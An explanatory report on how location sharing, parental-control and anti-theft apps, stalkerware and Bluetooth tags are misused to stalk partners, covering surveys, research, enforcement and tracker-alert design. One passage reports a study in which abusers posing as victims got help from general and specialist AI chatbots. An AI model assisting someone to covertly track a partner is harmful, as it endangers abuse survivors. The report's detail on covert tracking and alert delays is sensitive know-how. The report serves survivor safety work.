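# How safety tools for abuse survivors are repurposed for stalking, and how AI models should respond

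## Why the same tool can protect a survivor and serve an abuser

Location sharing is an ordinary phone feature that shows one person where another person's phone is on a map. A woman who has left a violent boyfriend might turn it on for a friend before walking home at night, so that the friend can call for help if she doesn't arrive. Another woman's husband might demand that she share her location with him at all times to prove she isn't having an affair. In both cases, the phone estimates its position and sends it to a company's server, which shows it to any account that has permission.

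The same difficulty affects apps for keeping track of children, Bluetooth trackers for keys and luggage, apps for recording evidence of abuse, and AI assistants that give advice about any of these. All of them have honest uses, and all can help someone control a partner.

The friend and the husband differ in whether the woman agreed freely, how much power they hold over her, and above all what happens when she turns the sharing off. The friend might text to ask if she got home, while the husband might shout or take the phone away. In *Slowly, Over Time, You Completely Lose Yourself*, a study of the trauma that coercive control causes, a participant called Alison described a partner who tracked her phone and still kept questioning her about where she was. She said she "was constantly made to feel" that she was lying.

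Consent is hard to establish because people often give it early in a relationship and later lose the ability to withdraw it. Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and 50 professionals who work with survivors for their 2018 study, *A Stalker's Paradise*. Twenty-eight of these participants described people who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was good. Once it turned bad, abusers demanded passwords with threats such as eviction. So a woman's agreement in the first month is weak evidence that she still consents in the second year. Her ability to stop sharing today without punishment would be better evidence, but an app can't observe that directly.

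Specialists mostly define this kind of abuse by people's conduct and its effects. *Defining and Conceptualizing Technology-Facilitated Abuse ("Tech Abuse")* (Koukopoulos, Janickyj and Tanczer, 2025) reports a Delphi study of 316 academics, practitioners and policymakers, a method in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see the group's earlier answers. Large majorities agreed that the concept should rest on the impact on the survivor (92%), the perpetrator's behaviour (90.4%) and the lack of consent (85.4%). Only about half thought the type of technology should matter.

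### The main terms

*The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines *intimate partner violence* as physical violence, sexual violence, stalking or psychological aggression by a current or former partner, including a dating partner. Physical violence is not required. A *survivor* is a person who lives with abuse or stalking or has lived through it. The *abuser* is the person who controls, monitors or stalks the survivor, usually a partner or ex-partner.

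*Coercive control* is a continuing pattern of monitoring, isolation, rules and threats that takes away a person's freedom. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses definitions for England and Wales that include cutting someone off from sources of support, regulating their everyday behaviour and depriving them of the means to resist or escape. A single act within the pattern, such as asking who called, can look trivial to an outsider. Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 offences of coercive control in the year to March 2026, although ONS warns that recent rises may reflect better recognition by officers.

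*Technology-facilitated abuse* is the use of phones, accounts, trackers or other technology to monitor, harass or control someone. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Stalking and surveillance* lists real-time location monitoring as one form, alongside abusive messages and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Researchers don't agree on what the term covers. Koukopoulos and colleagues found 149 competing terms in the literature, and most of the experts they consulted wanted a concept that included workplaces and strangers. Research on the misuse of safety tools is mainly about partners and ex-partners.

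A *dual-use app* has a legitimate purpose, such as finding a child or a lost phone, but can also be used to spy on a partner. *Stalkerware* is software made or sold for secretly monitoring another person's device. The distinction matters because a dual-use app can be a well-known product with millions of satisfied users, and can sit openly on a phone. Freed and colleagues heard 47 accounts of abusers tracking devices through location services, including anti-theft, parental and friend-finding tools. They heard of only three confirmed cases of spyware, though 15 participants suspected it. The study probably undercounted spyware, because no participant had used antivirus or similar tools to look for it.

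### How many people this affects

Large official surveys rarely record which app or device an abuser used. Instead, they count partners who monitor, partners who stalk, and tracking by anyone. The closest figure for Europe comes from *EU-wide survey highlights scale of psychological, economic, and cyber violence against women* (2026), in which the EU's agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and gender equality (EIGE) draw on more than 114,000 interviews with women. The U.S. Department of Justice has an older count of electronic tracking among stalking victims.

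| Place and period | What the survey counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, interviews 2020–2024 | Women whose intimate partner had monitored or tracked their location | 10.2% | FRA and EIGE |
| United States, 2023–2024 | Adults whose partner had ever monitored them by insisting on being told their whereabouts and activities | 18.6% of women, 13.9% of men | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
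| United States, 2023–2024 | Adults whom a partner had ever stalked | 12.2% of women, 4.2% of men | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
| England and Wales, year to March 2026 | People aged 16 and over who experienced abuse by a partner or ex-partner in the last year | 7.9% | ONS |
| Australia, 2022 | Adults who had ever experienced monitoring or control through technology, by anyone | 34% | AIHW |
| Australia, 2022 | Adults aged 18–65 who reported electronic tracking of their location without consent | 18% | AIHW |
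| United States, 2019 | Stalking victims whose whereabouts someone tracked with a device or app | 394,000 people, 14.4% of those stalked with technology | U.S. Department of Justice |

These rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the countries. Each survey also has its own weaknesses. Only 16.5% of the sample responded to the American survey of 2023–2024, which also left out homeless people and people living in institutions. The European figure may not describe the whole Union, because the agencies asked women their additional questions about technology-facilitated violence in only eight member states, according to FRA and EIGE's *EU Gender-based Violence Survey* (2026). The figure may also be too low, because people cannot report tracking they never discovered. FRA's *EU gender-based violence* makes this point about covert surveillance in general.

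In the two American rows on partners, women were about a third more likely than men to say that a partner had demanded to know their whereabouts, but nearly three times as likely to have experienced stalking by a partner. This is partly because the survey counted stalking only where the conduct was repeated and left the person fearful, threatened or concerned for someone's safety. Australian figures are similar. Men and women reported technology-based monitoring and control at close to the same rate (35% and 33%), while 20% of women and 6.8% of men had experienced stalking since the age of 15. Counting monitoring acts alone therefore makes the friend's kind of checking and the husband's look more alike than they are.

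Partners may account for most stalking of women in the United States, but they do not in every country. In CDC data, 12.2% of US women had been stalked by a partner. The National Resource Center on Domestic Violence's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025), a summary of the same data, reports that 22.5% had been stalked by anyone. But ONS (2024) found that a partner or ex-partner had stalked only 21% of the past year's stalking victims in England and Wales. In Australia, a partner or ex-partner was responsible for the most recent episode for 27% of women stalked by a man in the previous ten years. Partners appear to account for a larger share of location tracking. FRA attributes half of all GPS tracking and spying on women in the EU to them.

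The rates are far higher among people who seek help. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that 56% of people using the country's Women's Refuge services had experienced tracking and monitoring of their movements. Women's Refuge's policy adviser said abusers mostly did this through phone apps and only occasionally with separate trackers. The figure covers only people already in contact with a refuge service, so it does not represent the general population.

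### Four routes to misuse

An abuser can impose a tool on the survivor, get into a tool that the survivor already uses, learn from data that a tool leaks, or pose as a survivor to get help. An abuser may use several of these routes at once. The four routes are this report's own classification, and they cover only how something protective comes to serve an abuser. Freed and colleagues classify all technology-facilitated abuse, which they divide into ownership of devices and accounts, compromise of them, harmful messages, and exposure of private information. Most of the abuse they documented took no more technical skill than ordinary use of a product.

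An abuser who imposes a tool can appear generous. One survivor in New York had no phone, so her husband bought her one and put the contract in his name. He kept access to it, and the phone company refused to transfer the number to her because the account was his. Twenty participants in the study described abusers who had paid for the devices that survivors used. The husband who demands location sharing also imposes a tool, but he does it through pressure instead of a gift.

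Sometimes the survivor chose the tool herself and the abuser later gains access to it, without planting anything on her. Big Issue's *Technology is creating new ways for domestic abusers to track victims* describes Mina, a British woman who fled to emergency accommodation and accidentally left her smartwatch behind. The watch was linked to her phone through the cloud. Her abuser logged in, saw where she was and arrived at the refuge within days.

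An abuser may also need no access, because many products reveal information in normal use. WhatsApp shows a sender when the other person has read a message. A case manager told Freed and colleagues about a survivor who did not know how to turn this off, and whose abuser used it to rant that he knew she had seen his messages. A partner can also estimate fertility from the dates in a period-tracking app, and the British domestic abuse charity Refuge told Big Issue that abusers had used such data to time sexual assaults in order to cause a pregnancy.

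Posing as a survivor works against services that cannot see who is asking. Refuge has also described abusers who disguise their phone number, impersonate their target and cancel her appointments with agencies. An abuser could also pose as a survivor to an AI model. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested two general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for people facing partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Some of the questions collected from online forums read more like an abuser's than a survivor's, such as one asking for spyware that works on a particular iPhone. With every question, the general-purpose models also received a prompt that introduced the asker as a victim of partner abuse. The study found that all four systems could assist an abuser. The researchers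 sent the questions themselves, so the test does not show how many abusers try this.

### Why leaving does not end the danger, and removing a tool can increase it

Couples who separate usually stay connected through their technology for some time. They may share a phone plan, a cloud account or a child with a tablet, and the abuser still knows the answers to the survivor's password-reset questions, such as the name of her first school. At least seven survivors told Freed and colleagues that the abuser always managed to get in, whatever new accounts they opened. AIHW notes that when the couple have children, contact such as handovers can give a parent the chance to install or check a tracking device.

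Distance also changes how abusers use technology. An abuser who lives with the survivor can watch her in person and look through her phone while she sleeps. After she leaves, the phone may be the only way to reach her, and Freed and colleagues found that digital harassment often began or grew worse then. Only one of the survivors they spoke to still lived with the abuser.

National statistics seem to support the same point, but less clearly. In England and Wales, 6.9% of people reported abuse in the past year by an ex-partner and 1.5% by a current partner. ONS classes someone as an ex-partner based on the relationship on the day of the interview, so the larger figure includes abuse that took place while the couple were still together, and it does not measure how much followed the separation. In Australian homicide research cited by AIHW, 42% of women killed by an intimate partner had earlier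 been stalked by the man who killed them. Most stalking does not end in a killing, and the figure cannot be used to estimate any one survivor's risk, but it is a reason to take continued tracking seriously even when the abuser has not yet acted on the information.

A survivor who deletes the app or changes the password to stop the tracking may alert the abuser. If the woman whose husband demanded her location turns off sharing, his map goes blank, and he learns within minutes that something has changed. He may conclude that she is hiding an affair, getting advice from someone, or about to leave. The map had given him a sense of control without effort, and without it he may turn to interrogation, threats or violence, or look for another way to find her. Such an increase in abuse is called *escalation*, and a loss of access or control often triggers it.

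Survivors already act on this risk. An attorney told Freed and colleagues about a client who put up with digital harassment because she believed reporting it would put her in more danger. Mina's abuser changed methods after the police recovered her watch and she got rid of it. He paid a private investigator, who led him to her next refuge. When Prakash and colleagues graded the AI systems' answers, they treated a missing warning about escalation as a safety fault. People with experience of technology-facilitated abuse who reviewed answers for the study raised the same concern.

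This evidence comes from interviews, casework and expert judgement. None of these studies compared survivors who removed a tool with survivors who kept it, so they support a warning but don't show how often removal leads to harm. Removal can also destroy evidence, and this risk is easier to be sure of. A tracking app or a compromised account may be the best proof a survivor has for the police or a court. Leaving it in place is dangerous too, because the abuser can still see where she is while she plans.

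## Family-tracking and parental-control apps used on partners

A family-tracking app shows the members of a group where the others are on a live map. Life360, one of the most popular, has passed 100 million downloads on the Google Play Store. Parental-control apps go further. After installing one on a child's phone, a parent can limit screen time, block websites and, with some products, read the child's messages.

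Maier, Tanczer and Klausner tested 40 parental-control apps in 2024 to find out what they collect (*Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, 2025). Twenty came from the Play Store, and the other 20 were *sideloaded*, meaning that customers download them from the vendor's own website, so no store reviews them first. Most of the 40 offered access to some mix of location, text messages, call history and browsing history. All the sideloaded apps advertised social media monitoring, but only four of the Play Store apps mentioned it. The researchers found keystroke logging, screen recording and remote use of the camera only among the sideloaded apps.

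Whoever installed the app usually views this material on a website or in a companion app. The company may also store it, and may not keep it secure. Maier and colleagues cite a May 2024 leak that exposed almost 2.4 million email addresses from mSpy, a monitoring app marketed to parents. When hackers broke into two stalkerware firms in 2018, the exposed messages included one that read "You cheated" and others about problems at school that children seemed to have written. Apparently these firms' customers included both parents and suspicious partners.

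The Play Store apps and the sideloaded apps differed most in how visible they were to the person carrying the phone.

| What Maier and colleagues found | 20 Play Store apps | 20 sideloaded apps |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that disguised their name | 0 | 17 |
| Apps with no features specific to parenting, such as time limits or content filters | 0 | 5 |
| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 11.8 | 21 |
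| Apps using a permission that blocks ordinary uninstallation | 15 | 16 |
| Apps with a privacy policy that covered the app itself | 19 | 10 |
| Apps matching known technical traces of stalkerware | 3 | 8 |

The disguised apps typically had names such as "System Service" and icons that resembled the settings or Wi-Fi symbol. But the Play Store apps were almost as likely as the sideloaded ones to resist removal. This makes sense on a child's phone, because the child may try to delete the app to avoid a bedtime limit. On an adult's phone, the same feature makes it harder for her to withdraw consent, even if she gave it freely at first.

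### How the apps reach a partner's phone

Some abusers use these apps openly. *'I thought I'd been microchipped'*, a Sky News investigation (Franks, 2024), describes a woman called Caitlin whose partner persuaded her to install Life360 while she was pregnant, telling her it was for her safety. He then followed her movements, and if she wasn't where he expected, he demanded photos or shop receipts as proof. She said he would refuse to speak to her or turn violent. She has since moved house and changed her job, her car and her children's schools.

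Other abusers put a child-safety or anti-theft app on an adult's phone without telling her. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, 2018) quotes a forum user who wanted a hidden app to show him where his wife was. Another user recommended an anti-theft app from the official store. A legitimate anti-theft app has to work without alerting the thief, so it may well be able to secretly locate a phone or photograph whoever is holding it. An abuser can use these features against a partner just by installing the app on her phone. A case manager told the researchers about an abusive partner who kicked in a front door after tracking a woman's phone through "some secondary application" he had put on it.

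Some stalkerware is sold as child protection. Franks also interviewed Melody, whose ex-partner kept turning up in places she hadn't told anyone she would be. Her phone battery had been draining faster than usual, so she took it to a repair shop, where staff found mSpy, which had no icon and gave no notification. It let her ex-partner see her location, her diary, the people she had spoken to and what she had sent to the police and the court. Franks asked several security companies which stalkerware they commonly detected, and 14 of the 18 apps they listed were advertised as parental control. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky told her that this label helps vendors get around laws on covert surveillance.

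After US prosecutors charged the maker of an app called StealthGenie in 2014, some app vendors seem to have stopped advertising to people with "cheating partners" and started advertising to parents and employers instead, according to earlier research that Maier and colleagues cite. Spying apps are also presented as parental-control tools outside English-speaking countries. AhnLab's *The Dark Side of Parental Control Apps* reports that police in Busan, South Korea, arrested a suspect who had disguised one this way.

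Cases like Melody's are probably not the most common kind, though they are frightening and newsworthy. In New York, Freed and colleagues heard far more accounts of tracking through ordinary location services than of confirmed spyware. Survivors in these two situations also need different help. A technician could find and remove Melody's app, but Caitlin already knew about hers and needed a way to stop using it without provoking her partner.

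### The first study of the market

Chatterjee and colleagues were the first to study the apps that abusers can find and use on partners. They started with searches an abuser might type, such as "How to spy on my husband". They then ran the searches that the search engine suggested, and repeated this until nothing new appeared or they reached a set limit. They used this method, which they called snowball searching, on the Play Store for three months and on Apple's App Store for two weeks. A machine-learning classifier then discarded most of the irrelevant apps, and people checked what was left.

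Chatterjee's team found 2,473 dual-use apps on the Play Store through English-language searches in the United States alone, according to *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022). The team also examined 23 apps that the official stores did not carry. Only some of the apps were overt spyware. Most had a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone, recording calls, copying text messages to another device, tracking employees or keeping someone safe.

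Chatterjee and colleagues found that some developers of apps with legitimate purposes openly promoted them for spying on partners. They also found blog posts about catching a partner that redirected readers to an app's website, and paid adverts that appeared beside searches for partner surveillance. Posing as abusers, the researchers contacted customer support for a number of apps, including some from the official stores. Some support staff condoned the spying, while others warned against it.

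The team also collected 40 apps that claimed to detect spyware. They tested each one separately on a phone that carried apps an abuser could use, and recorded what it flagged. None of the 40 was good enough, because they did not treat dual-use apps as a threat. *Catch Me If You Scan*, a 2025 study by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings of how stalkerware changes over time, summarises the earlier result as showing that general antivirus services often flagged stalkerware, but dedicated mobile anti-spyware tools caught fewer than 7% of samples.

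A better scanner would not fully solve this problem. Almansoori and colleagues explain that a dual-use app behaves the same way whether a parent or an abuser is using it, so its code contains nothing malicious for a scanner to find. The only way they know to identify such apps in large numbers is to read the descriptions developers write for the app store.

ISDi, a different kind of tool, therefore checks a survivor's phone for the apps on Chatterjee's list during a consultation. Havron and colleagues tried it at a clinic in New York City where trained technologists advise survivors in person. In the clinic's first field study, consultations with 44 survivors uncovered possible spyware, compromised accounts and settings that an abuser could exploit. A scan for apps alone would have missed much of this. Amy, another woman in Franks's report, eventually found an iPad under the sofa. Her ex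 had used it to log in to her Apple account, so he could read her messages and email and look at her bank accounts without installing anything on her phone. The US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) advises people investigating suspected spyware to also consider all the other possible sources of the abuser's information.

### Searches in other languages

The 2018 study covered only English. Almansoori and colleagues repeated it in 15 languages and 27 countries, with native speakers checking the translated searches. Over 47 days in spring 2020, they collected 51,868 apps from the Play Store. They ran the classifier on English translations of the descriptions, then examined 350 apps from each language by hand. They labelled 854 as dual-use and estimated that the whole collection contained about 3,988, or roughly one app in thirteen. Their definition was slightly wider than the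 2018 study's because it included apps that work with a separate GPS tracker and leave no trace on the survivor's phone.

Searching only in English would have missed 28% of the dual-use apps the researchers labelled. A scanner built from English results may not recognise what is on the phones of survivors whose abusers search in another language, so the researchers added their findings to ISDi's database.

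Google's own safeguards were also uneven. The Play Store blocked 80% of English searches that referred explicitly to spying on a partner, but none in six of the other languages, including Hindi and Chinese. In Spanish, it suggested the search "track your husband". The researchers reported these findings to Google. Their figures are for the store in 2020.

The number of apps had fallen. In English searches from the United States, Almansoori and colleagues labelled 563 dual-use apps, compared with 2,473 two years before. This comparison is rough because they checked only a sample by hand. Stronger evidence of a decline is that about 83% of the apps on the 2018 list had disappeared from the store. A likely cause is that Google tightened its enforcement against couple-tracking apps after Chatterjee's team sent it their results. Almansoori and colleagues suggest that Google's ban on stalkerware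 later in 2020 may have been partly responsible, but their searches ended in June, before the ban, so it can't explain the drop.

### What app stores have done

In October 2018, Google limited access to text messages and call logs to apps that could show they needed it for their main function. In 2020, it banned stalkerware. Under that rule, a legitimate monitoring app must show a persistent notification, describe in its store listing what it collects, obtain verifiable consent and never hide itself. It must also carry a label in its code that identifies it as a monitoring tool.

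Vijay and colleagues followed four families of monitoring apps through these changes, analysing 82 versions dating from 2012 to 2025. Developers who sold only through their own websites ignored Google's rules. Those who wanted to stay in the store complied slowly or in part. mLite, a Play Store app from the makers of mSpy, kept the restricted permissions for most of a year after the deadline and added the monitoring label nearly three years late. Another developer split its product into two apps, keeping the one used by the watcher on the Play Store and offering the one that monitors the target's phone on its own website. Vijay and colleagues conclude that store rules mostly displace abusive functions rather than eliminate them.

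Store rules can still help when they push a feature onto a developer's website. One anti-theft app left the store in 2019 because of the rules on messages and calls, then returned in 2023 in a reduced form. The version on the developer's website could still take a photograph secretly on command, while the new store version could do so only after someone failed to unlock the phone. Vijay and colleagues describe this restriction as a way to make the function look legitimate, but it also prevents a person using the store version from photographing a partner at will.

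Sideloading also leaves more for a survivor or technician to notice. Google Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, detected 13 of the 20 sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested, and 17 of the 20 vendors told customers to turn it off. A survivor who finds it off and doesn't remember turning it off has reason to ask for help checking the phone, though this doesn't prove that a spying app is installed. Play Protect missed seven of the apps, so a clean scan doesn't prove that the phone is safe.

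Apple is stricter about where apps come from, and its reviewers rejected 27% of submissions in 2022, but spyware can still pass their review. *UltraMob* (2026), by the Italian digital-rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, describes spyware that was still available on the App Store when the group discovered it in November 2026. The group linked it to a commercial surveillance vendor, not to partner stalking.

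It is hard to say whether stalkerware has become more common overall. Gen Digital, which makes Avast and Norton antivirus, reported a 239% worldwide increase between 2020 and 2023. This figure presumably depends on what the company's products can recognise, so better detection would also raise it. New ways to sell the software have appeared. ASPI's *Digitally watched without consent* (2026) cites news reports from April 2026 that thousands of men had joined Telegram groups to buy spyware for monitoring their partners.

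### Regulators and prosecutors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has taken most of the action in the United States. In 2019 it settled with Retina-X Studios, which marketed its apps for monitoring children and employees. PortSwigger, a web security company, reports that Retina-X had to make its apps show an icon on the phones they monitored.

The FTC was much tougher on SpyFone two years later. SpyFone's apps let customers secretly follow a person's location, messages and online activity for as little as $99.95 a year, and customers had to disable security protections on the phone. Malwarebytes' *FTC bans SpyFone and its CEO from continuing to sell stalkerware* (2021) quotes the order, which barred the company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from "offering, promoting, selling, or advertising any surveillance app, service, or business."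 Commissioner Rohit Chopra still doubted that civil powers were enough, and The Record reported his view that federal and state enforcers should also look at criminal laws on hacking and wiretapping.

In June 2025, Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the ban or, failing that, to exempt a new business, according to the FTC order on the petition. The commission refused in December, finding that Zuckerman had not shown any change in the facts or the law that would justify reopening the case. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner's Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports that the commission also cited Zuckerman's failure to comply with the original order, including alleged failures to protect sensitive personal information in 2023. NNEDV, which had urged the commission to keep the ban, argues in *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025) that the ban deters other companies that might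 see secret surveillance of partners as a business opportunity.

Criminal cases are much rarer. In January 2026, Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to making and selling a product for secretly intercepting communications. In April, a federal judge in San Diego fined Fleming $5,000 and imposed supervised release, with no prison time beyond one day already served. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* notes that this was the first US stalkerware conviction since the maker of StealthGenie pleaded guilty in 2014 and received a $500,000 fine. Smalley reports in *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* that Homeland Security investigators had looked into more than 100 stalkerware companies since June 2021. Fleming may have been one of the easier ones to convict, having recommended the product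 in a YouTube video for watching a spouse and said that the spouse wouldn't be able to see it. A company that sells the same functions but talks only about children gives prosecutors less evidence.

British law targets the person who installs the software rather than the company that makes it. Installing it on someone else's device without their consent is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, but experts told Franks that prosecutors rarely use the act in domestic abuse cases. Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner, wants companies to have an enforceable duty to consider from the outset how people might misuse their products.

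By late 2026 the SpyFone ban was still in force, and the first American conviction in over a decade had ended in a fine equal to the price of about 50 of SpyFone's cheapest annual subscriptions. Neither penalty is likely to deter a large vendor much, though a lifetime ban from the industry is the more serious threat.

### The case for keeping these apps

Chatterjee and colleagues, who documented the harm these apps can do, thought dual-use apps would stay in app stores and probably should. They wanted better ways to detect the apps on a survivor's phone, rather than a blanket ban.

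One reason is that many people rely on them. About 80% of parents in the United Kingdom use some form of parental control, according to an Internet Matters report cited by Maier and colleagues. Some of those parents have a child who has already encountered bullying or grooming online. Families also use location sharing in emergencies, and slides from an FTC event include a Life360 story about the app helping to rescue someone's daughter. This is the company's own account, and it shows a possible benefit but not how often it occurs.

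Survivors use the same functions, for example to let a friend track their location on the walk home. They might also want to know that their children have arrived safely at school. Several parental-control products include a panic button, and some can check a phone for spyware.

A ban would not remove location tracking from phones. NNEDV says that someone can misuse Apple's Find My, Google Maps or Snapchat to see where a person is. Without Life360, Caitlin's partner could have used one of these.

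Parental-control apps can compromise a child's privacy even when parents use them for their stated purpose. *Angel or Devil*, a 2020 study by Feal and colleagues, examined 46 of these apps with a combined 20 million installations. Of the apps studied, 34% sent personal information without appropriate consent, and 72% shared data with other companies without mentioning it in their privacy policies.

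These arguments support keeping location sharing, time limits and content filters, but not everything vendors sell as parental control. Twelve of the 20 sideloaded apps promoted monitoring of dating apps such as Tinder, which people under 18 aren't allowed to use. Probably few parents need that, or need to turn on a camera without the child knowing. Vendors of sideloaded apps say that children would get round the controls if the apps weren't hidden. But most of the Play Store apps already resist removal without pretending to be part of the phone's software, so a parent worried about deletion doesn't need secrecy as well.

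### Whether a visible notice is enough

Google's 2020 rule and the Retina-X settlement both rely on telling the monitored person that the app is there. Eva Galperin, a co-founder of the Coalition Against Stalkerware, told Franks that software that hides on a phone is "de facto abusive". Maier likewise considers a notification that the app is running to be one sign of a genuine parental-control product.

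Melody lived in fear because she did not know how her ex kept finding her, and at one point she wondered if someone had put a microchip in her. With a clear notification of the tracking on her screen, she could have gone to the police or a support service much sooner. She would still have needed advice before deleting anything, because her ex would have noticed when the information stopped.

The person who reads the notice also has to understand it. Vijay and colleagues found that a 2025 version of mSpy displayed the notification that Android requires, but with the title "Foreground Service", which most people would assume was part of the phone. A rule that requires only a notification can't prevent this. The rule would also have to require that the notification identify the app, the data it collects and who receives that data.

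Even a perfect notice would have changed nothing for Caitlin, because she installed Life360 herself and knew that her partner was watching. Her knowledge probably made the app more useful to him, since she had to plan each trip around what he would see and keep the receipts in case he asked. Amy described a similar effect: "You make sure there's nothing to report." Galperin believes that a person in a coercively controlling relationship who agrees to download tracking software has not consented at all.

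More privacy settings would not necessarily have helped Caitlin either. Recent versions of Android let users share an approximate location instead of an exact one. When Vijay and colleagues chose this option during setup, one monitoring app stopped working, and another kept returning them to the settings page until they granted the exact location. Even if an app accepted the approximate location, a partner who demands to know which shop she is in would see at once that she had changed something.

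App stores can check whether an app's tracking notice is missing or misleading, and either is strong evidence against the app. A clear notice is only weak evidence that the person agreed to be tracked. To learn whether she did, someone would have to ask her in private what happens when she turns the tracking off.

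## Bluetooth trackers and the alerts meant to stop stalking

A Bluetooth tracker, or *tag*, is a small battery-powered device that people attach to keys, luggage or a bicycle to help find them. Apple launched the best-known one, the AirTag, in 2021. An abuser can put a tag in the survivor's car or her child's bag and follow it on his own phone, without needing access to hers. Tags are probably less common in partner abuse than phone apps, judging by reports from New Zealand's Women's Refuge. But a tag leaves no app on the survivor's phone for a technician to find, so she depends on her phone to detect the tag itself.

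### How the network finds a tag

A typical tag has no GPS or internet connection. Every few seconds it broadcasts a short Bluetooth message with an identifier. Another person's phone that passes within range sends a report with its own position to the network's server, where the tag's owner can look it up. Fossaceca and Rescorla (2025), in *Finding Tracking Tags*, call this a crowdsourced network because strangers' phones do the locating. The network works best where there are many phones, so a tag on an empty country road may go unreported for a long time.

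If identifiers never changed, the company running the server could follow every tag, and anyone who had once picked up a tag's identifier could look up where the tag went next. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026) lists both as risks of a naive design. To reduce these risks, tags change their identifiers regularly. The owner's phone can still recognise its tag because both compute the same sequence of identifiers from a shared secret key and the time. The sequence looks random to everyone else.

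In Apple's network, the tag broadcasts a public key, which a passing phone uses to encrypt the location report it sends. Only the owner's devices have the matching private key, so Apple can't read the reports it stores.

### How a phone recognises a tag that is following someone

An *unwanted-tracking alert* warns a phone's user that someone else's tracker is moving with them. The phone has to recognize that the tag it detected at the office is the same one it detected at home, which is difficult because the tag's identifier changes.

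Employees of Apple and Google set out a solution in *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers* (Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues, 2026). While a tag is near its owner's phone, it changes its identifier every 15 minutes. After more than 30 minutes apart from the owner, it enters *separated mode* and keeps the same identifier for 24 hours. The tag also broadcasts which mode it is in. Other people's phones check for a separated tag that keeps turning up as they move. They don't give alerts about tags whose owners are nearby, because otherwise passengers on a bus would get warnings about each other's keys.

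This document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group is trying to turn it into a standard, but progress has been slow. In spring 2026, the group's status page, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, listed the group's own drafts on tags and on finding them as expired, and only the threat model by Delano and colleagues was still active. The timings in this section therefore come from the companies' draft of June 2026, which is not yet a standard.

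Keeping one identifier for a day weakens privacy, because someone with Bluetooth receivers in several places could recognise a separated tag each time it passed. This hardly matters if the tag is on a lost umbrella, but if it is on a bag that the owner's daughter is carrying, that person could track her movements.

Delano and colleagues describe a possible remedy by Eldridge and colleagues that uses *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces that reveal it only when someone has collected enough of them. As a simple example, suppose a tag's hidden identity is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each broadcast contains a new point on that line. One point reveals nothing about where the line crosses, so a receiver needs two broadcasts to draw the line and identify the tag.

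A real system would use a more complicated curve, so that a phone needs many broadcasts. A passing stranger's phone would pick up too few, but a phone travelling in the same car would soon have enough. The visible identifier could then change every 60 seconds, even in separated mode. The scheme needs two Bluetooth messages instead of one, and Delano and colleagues want more research on how well it works when several tags are nearby.

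### Theft, privacy and stalking

Designers of these tags have three aims: to help owners find stolen goods, to hide owners' movements from outsiders, and to warn people who are being followed. Secret sharing could reduce the conflict between privacy and warnings, but not the one between warnings and finding stolen goods.

A phone alerts its owner when someone else's tag is moving with them, but it can't tell whether the owner is a survivor with a tag planted in her car or a thief riding a stolen bicycle with a tag under the saddle. The thief gets the same alert and can use it to find the tag and throw it away.

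Tile, another maker of trackers, has an anti-theft mode that hides tags from its own safety scan to help owners recover stolen goods. Customers must submit identity documents and a selfie to use it. Delano and colleagues consider this check inadequate, because a record of who owns the tag helps only after the person being followed has found it, and the mode is designed to keep tags from being found. They recommend that no one be able to bypass the alerts under any circumstances. Some thieves would then find the tags too, but this seems acceptable because losing a bicycle is less harmful than being stalked.

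Giving up owners' privacy is harder to justify because survivors also own tags. A survivor might keep one on her keys, and a stalker who could track it would not need to plant another. Delano and colleagues therefore give equal weight to the privacy of tag owners and the safety of people who might be followed.

### One day with a planted tag

Suppose a woman's ex-husband leaves a tag in her car at 8 a.m. and walks away. She drives to work, sees a solicitor at 2 p.m., gets home at 6 p.m. and goes out again at 8 the next morning.

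Ledvina and colleagues specify when the tag must change mode and make a sound, but Apple and Google decide when the phone shows an alert. People suing Apple cite a delay of 4 to 8 hours, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). That figure is an allegation, not the result of a controlled test, but it gives a rough idea of how long someone might be tracked before their phone alerts them.

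| Time | What the tag does | What it means for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 a.m. | Still counts as near its owner | Her phone gives no alert |
| 8:30 a.m. | Enters separated mode, with an identifier that lasts 24 hours | Passing phones report where the tag is, and her phone can start to recognise it |
| 12:30–4:30 p.m. | Continues broadcasting | Her phone shows an alert, if the alleged delay is right and runs from 8:30 |
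| 4:30 p.m.–8:30 a.m. | Starts checking for movement at a random time in this period | The tag makes a sound when the car next moves |
| 8:30 a.m. the next day | Changes its identifier | Her phone has to recognise the tag again |

On these timings, her ex-husband could see that she had visited a solicitor before she knew about the tag.

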